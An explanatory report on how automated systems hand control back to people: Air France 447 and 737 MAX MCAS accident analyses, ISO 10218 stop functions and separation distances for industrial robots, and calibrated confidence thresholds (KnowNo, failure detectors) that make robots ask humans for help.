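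A different rule later silenced the stall warning. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. This prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors to give a meaningful reading. As the captain returned to the cockpit, the angle of attack passed 40 degrees, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

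Because of this rule, the warning sounded again when the pilot flying lowered the nose, since the airflow over the sensors improved and their readings became valid. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should raise the nose, when he needed to lower it. BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then, so the rule probably did not change the outcome, but it made it much harder for the captain to work out what was happening. BEA recommended that EASA review how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

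### A correct detection without an explanation

The flight-control computers on flight 447 had a check for blocked probes, which correctly detected the fault within about a second. But the crew received control without a usable account of what had failed, because the messages listed what had switched off but not why, and none showed that the airspeed measurements disagreed.

The missing message does not by itself explain the crash, because both copilots remarked within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds. A clear message would have confirmed this and, more importantly, could have shown them that nothing else was broken. The copilot who was not flying seems to have lacked that assurance. He switched the other pilot's display to a backup source for speed and also changed its source for the aircraft's attitude, which had been working. Changing the speed source prolonged the false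 reading on that display, because the original source was about to recover.

The crew also had to match the fault to its procedure. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but at low altitude and without the many messages they faced on the flight. The two copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, which fits Bainbridge's point about loss of practice. BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

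### Crews who recovered

In all thirteen earlier cases the BEA examined, the autopilot disconnected without any action from the crew, and every aircraft stayed within its safe flight envelope. Apart from some deliberate descents, altitudes varied by no more than about a thousand feet. The airspeed readings remained invalid for up to three minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than on flight 447.

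These crews had no better explanation of the fault than the crew of flight 447. Four did not identify it as unreliable airspeed, and the recorded flights showed no signs that any crew had carried out the procedure for it. Nine had stall warnings, which many pilots considered inconsistent with the situation. They differed from the crew of flight 447 mostly in that they held a normal cruising attitude or descended.

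The thirteen cases therefore show that an unexplained disconnection does not always end badly. Pilots can manage without a diagnosis when the aircraft is stable and they make only small corrections. The cases don't give a failure rate, because BEA could study only events for which it had enough data. In a further case, on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, the safety margin was smaller. Both pilots pulled back after the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. They pushed forward hard in response to the stall warnings, and the aircraft survived four rough minutes.

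Routine disconnections are safer still. Pilots switch off the autopilot before most landings at a moment they choose, when they already know the aircraft's speed and what they are about to do. On flight 447, the disconnection was the first sign of trouble, and it happened at night and in cloud.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew about probe icing and were replacing probes, but they thought that having a procedure kept the remaining risk low. Crews were not using the procedure, and nobody acted on this because the earlier flights had ended safely. During certification, the loss of airspeed had been classed as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would diagnose it quickly.

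### MCAS and the sensor it ignored

Boeing gave the same classification to a false activation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on its 737 MAX. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports. The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States.

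The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

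The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. A high reading from either could activate MCAS, which did not check it against the other. Comparing the two readings could have shown that something was wrong, though not which sensor was at fault.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

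On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew then appear to have used the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged short electric movements of the stabilizer, which suggest the switches were on again. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

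MCAS never handed over control. The pilots were already flying by hand, so a useful takeover request would have had to include a warning that MCAS was moving the stabilizer because of a faulty sensor, and an instruction to use the cutout switches. They received no such signal, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual. MCAS kept acting on bad data, whereas the A330's automation had stopped acting when its data became unreliable. The 737 MAX pilots had to work out for themselves what was moving the stabilizer.

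The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error. The captain noticed the unwanted trim and cut its power with the cutout switches. When he restored power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and left it off. The crew trimmed the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. Recovery was therefore possible, but this crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help and needed an experiment to find the cause. According to the NTSB's summary of the preliminary report, the captain told an engineer after landing about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The summary does not list the stabilizer among the symptoms he reported, so the next crew was no closer to an explanation.

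### Four seconds and several alerts

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement, take "immediate action" to reduce the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that the guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

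Response time alone does not explain what went wrong, though. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered MCAS, but they did not recognise its movements as a stabilizer fault or cut power to the stabilizer. The fault may have been hard to recognise because MCAS stopped and started, whereas Boeing's reasoning referred to a continuous nose-down movement.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but received none of the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would produce. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the left and right speed and altitude readings differed. On the Ethiopian flight, a general caution light also came on.

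The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected (quoted in AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). The NTSB also criticised the FAA's guidance for allowing such assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

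Closely connected systems make the problem worse, because each one that uses a faulty reading can raise its own alert. On the MAX, a single bad sensor affected the stall warning and the displayed speed and altitude. On the A330, a single cause switched off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight protections. Pilots who see several alerts may reasonably think several things have failed, and each alert may point to a different procedure. Both Lion Air crews had alerts about airspeed and altitude, but the switches that would have stopped MCAS were part of the stabilizer procedure.

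FAA researchers had already written in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it difficult to identify the primary failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. After flight 447, BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning to help crews understand what had triggered the automation's checks. The file on that recommendation closed in February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

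Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered its first remedy, a change to the flight manual that added the symptoms of a false sensor reading and instructions to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed those switches within moments of the second nose-down movement but still lost the aircraft. This suggests that an explanation helps less if it comes after the automation has put the aircraft in a difficult state.

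### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. In November 2020 the FAA allowed it to fly again with new software that compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not activate and the pilots get an alert. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it moves the stabilizer only so far that pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column alone.

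With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which one is wrong, so it disables MCAS whenever they disagree. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison would still miss a common-cause fault that gave both sensors the same false reading. BEA mentions one such case, an Airbus A320 that crashed in 2008 during an improvised demonstration of its stall protection, which did not work because the angle-of-attack sensors were blocked. The limits on how often and how far MCAS can act are at least as important as the comparison, because they apply even when both sensors are wrong.

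Pilot training also changed. MAX pilots in the United States had to complete simulator sessions that covered MCAS before they could fly the aircraft again. A broader US rule from 2013, which airlines had to meet by March 2019, requires simulator training in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. The rule was mainly a response to the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo. In the summer of 2009, Air France had added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in the less protected mode and an approach to a stall. European rules later required new airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

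Certification rules in the United States and Europe now require Pitot probes on new types of airliner to work in ice crystals. In December 2020 the US Congress set a two-year transition, after which new airliner types must have alerting systems that help crews decide which failure to deal with first. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX when the transition ended. Congress exempted them but required Boeing to equip the MAX with a calculated third source for the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

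## Industrial robots that stop when an independent safety system tells them to

Most factory robots, unlike airliners, can stop where they are. They stand on a fixed base, so a stopped robot usually stays in place and harms nobody. Engineers have therefore built robot safety around stopping, which means that a person who walks too close to a robot doesn't have to take over its task or even know what the task was.

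The main international rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers the finished installation and mainly concerns integrators, the firms that combine a robot with tools, conveyors and guards. The standard applies only to workplaces that admit working adults but not the public.

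The revision incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the new one drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now be called collaborative, because safety depends on the whole installation. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

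### A safety system outside the robot's program

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, divides a safety system into detection, evaluation and reaction. A sensor detects a person, a separate safety controller evaluates the signal, and a set of switches cuts the power to the motors.

The choice of sensor depends on how people approach the robot. A laser scanner monitors an area of floor, and a light curtain is a row of beams across an opening. Programmers often have to stand inside the guarded area while the robot has power, so they carry an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person might do either. In this mode the robot may move at no more than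 250 millimetres per second, according to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

Safety systems have duplicate parts so that one failure doesn't disable them. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, which Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the button's signal travels through two channels and an input module compares them. Either of two heavy-duty switches can cut the motors' power, and the controller monitors both switches.

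If the two channels disagree, the controller stops the robot. A robot cell can treat any detected fault as if a person were in danger, so unlike the A330, it doesn't need a third channel and a vote. This reduces production somewhat, but it means that most faults in the safety system stop the robot.

The detection and evaluation stages of the Siemens design together have an estimated 5.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one every 170 million hours. One of the methods behind such estimates assumes that a tenth of failures affect both channels at once. The estimate covers only equipment failures, so it leaves out cases such as a worker climbing into the cell where there is no sensor.

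Nothing in this chain depends on the software that plans the robot's task. That software may use a camera to recognise parts and give each one a confidence score, but a high score can't keep the robot moving when someone breaks a light beam. This makes the safety system a fairly pure example of an external check.

Part of the independent safety system is now software too. The 2025 edition treats programmed limits on where a robot may move as full safety functions. It requires an assessment of cyber threats, as well as checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether anyone has changed the settings. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an intruder on the network could reprogram the robot or switch off its safety functions, so both the robot's program and the check on it are vulnerable.

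### Kinds of stop and who may restart

ISO 10218 distinguishes three stopping functions. A normal stop is part of ordinary operation. A safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop when it detects someone, and a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The emergency stop is a backup because it works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button.

Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power:

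- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brakes the robot under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the robot under control and leaves the power on, while the safety system monitors that it stays still.

After a protective or emergency stop, the safety system normally holds the robot until someone resets it. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency button, and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel.

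A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing it, so a clear sensor isn't enough reason to restart the robot. The person may have left, or may be standing next to the robot. A human can look into the cell before pressing the reset, but the reset's safety then depends on that check, and in a large cell with several machines a colleague may be out of sight.

OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

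As an exception, a robot may restart automatically after a Category 2 stop if sensors continuously monitor the whole guarded area for people and the system has established that nobody is left inside. A beam across the entrance isn't enough, because it can't show that the area is empty.

### The protective separation distance

When a robot works without a fence, the safety system has to stop it before a person can reach it. Integrators calculate the necessary distance with a formula that the 2025 edition made a binding part of the standard. In the notation of *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), the protective separation distance is:

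S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

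Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | given | 0.20 m |
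| Allowances for intrusion and position errors | given | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | sum | 1.24 m |

The robot must begin to stop while the person is still at least 1.24 metres away. The person's movement accounts for more than half of that distance. A faster reaction by the safety system reduces how far the person and the robot each move before the robot stops.

A faster robot needs a larger separation distance. If the robot moved at 2 metres per second and braked equally hard, its stopping time would double to 0.6 seconds and its stopping distance would quadruple to 0.8 metres. The separation distance would then be 2.42 metres. Many cells therefore have two zones, and the robot slows down when a person enters the outer one and stops when a person enters the inner one.

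The formula gives a worst case only if its assumptions hold. It assumes a standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, and could reach the robot in the example before it had stopped. The assumed speed can also be set too low. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small, which would cut the distance in the example to 0.92 metres.

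Another approach, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure anyone. The standard lists pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body. Integrators often combine the two methods, so the robot runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a harmless speed when someone approaches.

### Where robots injure people

Most of these safeguards protect people while the robot does its normal work, but many accidents happen at other times. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent of them, and installation or preparation for 11 percent. The other 46 percent happened during operation, but in abnormal jobs such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

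These figures suggest that maintenance is especially dangerous, since workers presumably spend far fewer hours repairing robots than running them. They don't show how well the safety systems worked, because nobody counted the accidents those systems prevented.

Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, and in 148 of those the worker had gone into a dangerous place or touched a dangerous part. Classifying the accidents this way blames the worker without explaining why a person could get there while the robot was able to move. A missing or bypassed guard would explain many such cases equally well. Lee and colleagues trace the behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines.

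They also examined three companies' risk assessments, which determine the safeguards a robot gets. Together the assessments listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical. None concerned job stress or the worker's state of mind. A safety controller responds only to hazards that somebody has specified, so it doesn't protect workers from those the assessment missed, however reliable the hardware is.

A safeguard can itself create a hazard. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 accident in which a robot killed a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience by trapping him between its rear end and a steel safety bar. He had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. In a similar example from OSHA, a worker could enter the robot's space without triggering a protective stop, and a badly placed "safety pole" created the crushing point.

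A more recent death shows that workers are not safe just because a robot is stationary. On 18 June 2016, the assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. According to the US Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, she was troubleshooting the fault when one of the robots started up. It crushed her, and she died of her injuries.

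US rules require lockout/tagout for such work. Before servicing a machine, workers cut off its energy supply and lock it in the off position, so no signal can start the machine until they remove the lock. Prosecutors said that clearing a sensor fault counted as servicing (The Star, 2023) and that nobody had locked out the machinery in the cell. Supervisors were present, according to Manufacturing Dive. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard, and a judge ordered it to pay $1.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2020).

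Lockout would have worked whatever caused the restart, which makes it a very strong external check, but people have to apply it every time. A worker who expects to clear a fault in a minute has an obvious reason to skip it. OSHA lists time pressure, whether from the employer or the workers themselves, among the common sources of robot accidents.

The 2025 edition addresses some of this. Risk assessments must consider misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, and the list of tasks to assess for an installation has grown from 10 to 22. A new annex gives guidance on stopping people from bypassing safeguards at stations where they load parts by hand. The longer list should help assessors catch more hazards, though they will still miss any that nobody thinks of.

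### What needless stops cost

Every false alarm wastes production time, and frequent stops give people a reason to bypass the robot's safeguards. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of German integrators in which 75 percent of respondents said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots.

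Their own study deals with people who walk through a robot's protective zone on the way to somewhere else. The robot has to stop and restart each time. A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by enter it. The best size therefore depends on the foot traffic around the cell, which the integrator doesn't know when installing the cell.

The researchers used a camera to record where people went over several shifts, then calculated how often each possible zone would have stopped the robot. In one cell they could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 percent on average across two cells. The gain is useful, but it comes from only two companies, whose full data are confidential.

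The camera system only made recommendations, and a safety engineer had to review them before any change was made. An error in its person-tracking model could produce bad advice but couldn't prevent a stop. The companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company, partly because any change to an approved safety system requires a new risk assessment.

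*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference in simulation. A robot arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds while a recorded person moved around it. With a standard separation monitor, it completed 41 cycles, or one every six minutes. With a controller that predicted the person's movement and could steer around them, it completed 994, or one every 15 seconds.

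The faster controller achieved this partly by letting the arm leave its planned path, which in a real factory could make it hit a wall or confuse the person beside it. So Parma and colleagues also tested a version that limits how far the arm can stray, which reduced the average deviation by 63 percent. The standard monitor would have stopped the arm less if the recorded person had come close less often.

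### Robots that are not safe when they stop

OSHA notes that a conventional robot moves predictably as long as its parts and surroundings stay the same, which lets an integrator list the hazards of each task. This is harder when a robot uses AI to choose its movements in response to what its sensors detect. The separation distance still works, because it depends on the robot's speed and braking, not on how it chooses its movements. But hazards that depend on the task, such as a sharp object the robot has picked up, are easier to miss.

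If a safety system cuts the power to a walking humanoid robot, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop should protect. Existing standards treat the unpowered state as the safe one, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. Industrial humanoids still have no dedicated safety standard.

To test how well the usual methods would work, they built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, which picked up and put down a small cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stand still and keep its balance. The robot also had to stand still if the connection failed.

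Established methods could assess the stop function up to the point where the independent safety controller sent the command. After that, the stop depended on the same software that moved the robot and kept it balanced, which ran on a computer without a safety rating. The command could also arrive mid-step, when the robot had only one foot on the ground.

One approach Ding and colleagues discuss is to train a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely, and to intervene before the robot loses that ability. This might prevent many falls, but the network produces only a probability, and a certifier needs a guarantee. It would also make the decision to stop depend on a confidence estimate again.

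## Robots that ask for help when a confidence threshold is crossed

Suppose a person asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A light curtain stops a robot when someone steps too close, but it can't detect that the robot is holding the wrong bowl. No part has failed and nobody has entered a danger zone, so the robot's own uncertainty has to trigger a question about which bowl the person means.

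*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask. A language model proposes several next steps, and the robot asks a human if more than one remains plausible. Researchers have since extended the idea to cases where the robot can't do what the user wants, to changing conditions, and to models that control a robot's movements directly.

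### How KnowNo sets its threshold

The language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, and generates four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and prompts the model to answer with a single letter. The model's probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

Ren and colleagues used letters because a model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. When they scored full sentences instead, a simulated robot given vague instructions about how many objects to move asked for help in every trial, compared with 79 percent of trials when they used letters.

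The confidences may still be misleading. A model could assign 0.9 to answers that turn out to be right only six times in ten. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, corrects for this by checking the model against tasks with known answers. It requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). KnowNo applies it in five steps:

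1. Collect N calibration tasks from the same source as the tasks the robot will face, and label the right option in each.
2. Give each task a score, which is one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores. The threshold q is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
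4. In a new task, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. Act if exactly one option passes, and ask a human otherwise.

Suppose there are 19 calibration tasks and ε is 0.1. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, options with a confidence of 0.25 or more pass. For simplicity, the new tasks below have only four options.

| Confidences in a new task | Options that pass | What the robot does |
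|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | two | asks |
| 0.70, 0.27, 0.02, 0.01 | two | asks |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | one | acts |

The robot asks for help when its top option has a confidence of 0.70 but acts when it has one at 0.60, because in the first case a second option also passes the threshold.

The 90 percent comes from how the scores rank. The new task also has a score, which is unknown because the right option is unknown. If the task comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the right option passes.

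The argument works even if the model's confidences are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two option letters. The robot still met the target of 85 percent correct plans, but it needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

A small calibration set can also be unusually easy by chance. With 19 tasks, about one batch in twelve would give a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a slightly stricter threshold, which made it 99 percent likely that their batch would meet the target. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

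Tasks with several decisions need a different score, because each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo scores the whole sequence by its worst step. If the model's confidence in the right option is 0.9, then 0.4, then 0.7, the score is 0.6 (1 − 0.4). The error rate then applies to the whole task rather than to each step.

### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo mainly with a simpler method, Simple Set, which treats the model's confidences as accurate. Simple Set adds options from most to least likely until their total confidence exceeds the target. With confidences of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and a target of 0.9, it would keep three options, one more than KnowNo keeps in the example above.

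In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. Each method ran 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85 percent. At the same success rate, it needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set.

Ren and colleagues also tested two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food by a person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the model knew. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items, put them in drawers or threw them away. To make the comparison fair, they loosened Simple Set's target until it planned as well as KnowNo in simulation.

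| Task and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help almost doubled the success rate in food sorting, but the robot asked in nearly every trial. In the kitchen, the model picked a correct plan without help in 62 percent of trials, so it needed help in about 38 percent. The robot asked in 67 percent, so at least 29 trials in 100 included a question it could have skipped. Some of these questions were reasonable, because a robot that guesses between two bowls will sometimes be right by luck.

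### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees a success rate averaged over tasks like the calibration tasks, not the safety of any particular task. If one task in ten is dangerous, a robot that fails all of the dangerous tasks and no others still meets a 90 percent target. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as one failure, the same as putting a drink in the wrong drawer. Better statistics can't fully solve the problem of relying on an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, for arbitrary continuous data, no method can guarantee the rate for each individual case.

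An average can also include lucky guesses. In one kitchen scenario, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without specifying which drawer. Only the top drawer passed the confidence threshold, so the robot would have acted without asking. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the robot's choice to a bias in the model.

The argument about rank fails if new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. A threshold calibrated in an office kitchen comes with no guarantee in a hospital kitchen, or in the same office once people start phrasing their requests differently.

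The model may also fail to propose the right action. The right answer is then "an option not listed here", and a human has to supply the action. This works only if that option passes the confidence threshold. If the only option that passes is a wrong one, the robot carries it out.

The guarantee assumes that the human answers correctly, that the description of the scene is accurate and that the robot can carry out its plan. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen, where the robot's movements succeeded only about 86 percent of the time. The failed movements explain most of the gap between 87 percent correct plans and 76 percent completed tasks.

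### Telling an unclear request from an impossible one

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements, and a second network predicts what the cameras would show after each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, then chooses the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

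Conformal prediction again determines which options pass. If only one action passes, the robot takes it. If several options pass, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to steer it through the task and learns from the correction. Clarifying the request wouldn't help in this case, because the robot can't do what the user wants.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the score so that every acceptable option has to pass, not just one. This addresses the drawer problem, since both drawers would fit the request. With 80 calibration scenes, the method met its 85 percent target in simulation and on a real arm that placed cups and inserted blocks.

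They compared the human effort required with that of two other approaches. In one, a person watches the robot and steps in when they see fit. In the other, the robot asks for a correction when several copies of its control network disagree.

| Share of steps with human intervention | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
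| A person decides when to step in | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Robot asks when its networks disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

Disagreement between networks is a poor trigger here because there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so the networks can choose different movements that would all succeed. For block insertion, the advantage over having a person watch is small, and it depends partly on Yuan and colleagues' choice to count each spoken question as a single step, although answering one may take a person longer.

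Improving the planning model can also reduce how often a robot asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains a language model so that fewer options pass the calibrated confidence threshold, and reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than its baselines.

### When the model outputs movements

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs movements. The model produces no list of options to show a human, so researchers usually train a separate detector that gives each moment a failure score, with a calibrated threshold. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

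The model's confidence in its own output is a weak predictor of failure. *SAFE* measures detectors by how often they give a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50 percent. On new tasks in simulation, scores based on the model's output probabilities averaged 54 to 62 percent, while a small network that used the model's internal activations reached 78 percent. However, the output probabilities may contain more information than a single number captures. *INSIGHT* (2025) found that changes in these probabilities over time predicted the need for help far better than one static score.

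A robot that asks for help whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar can ask needlessly much of the time. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a model in 1,400 simulated runs with changes such as different lighting, camera positions, layouts or wording. The model still succeeded in 751 of them, so a robot that asked for help every time would have asked needlessly in more than half. The paper's detector therefore combines the type of change with the robot's behaviour so far. In 85 percent of comparisons between a failed run and a successful one, it rated the failed run as more likely to fail after seeing 60 actions, in runs of up to 220.

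### Calibrating for misses as well as false alarms

*SAFE* sets its threshold using successful runs only, which limits how often the detector raises a false alarm but not how many failures it misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls both. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect in time. The method then searches for a threshold that meets both targets with 90 percent confidence, and reports if it finds none.

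In four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets, the calibration method found no threshold that met the limits on both false alarms and missed failures. In the rest, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of these experiments, compared with at most 21 percent for two earlier calibration methods, and the missed-failure limit held in 57 to 90 percent. These percentages are rough, because a single experiment can change them by 10 points or more, but they suggest that calibration becomes much less reliable on new tasks without becoming useless.

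The refusals are themselves useful, because they show when the detector isn't good enough for the target. The earlier methods can still produce a threshold in that case, and the user can't tell this from the threshold alone.

A detector that stays within both limits can still raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose it catches 80 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of successful runs. If 400 of 1,000 runs fail, it raises 320 correct alarms and 60 false ones. If a better robot fails in only 50 of 1,000 runs, the same detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a minimum share of alarms that will be correct. This minimum was 58 to 71 percent in their tests, but it depends on how often the robot fails.

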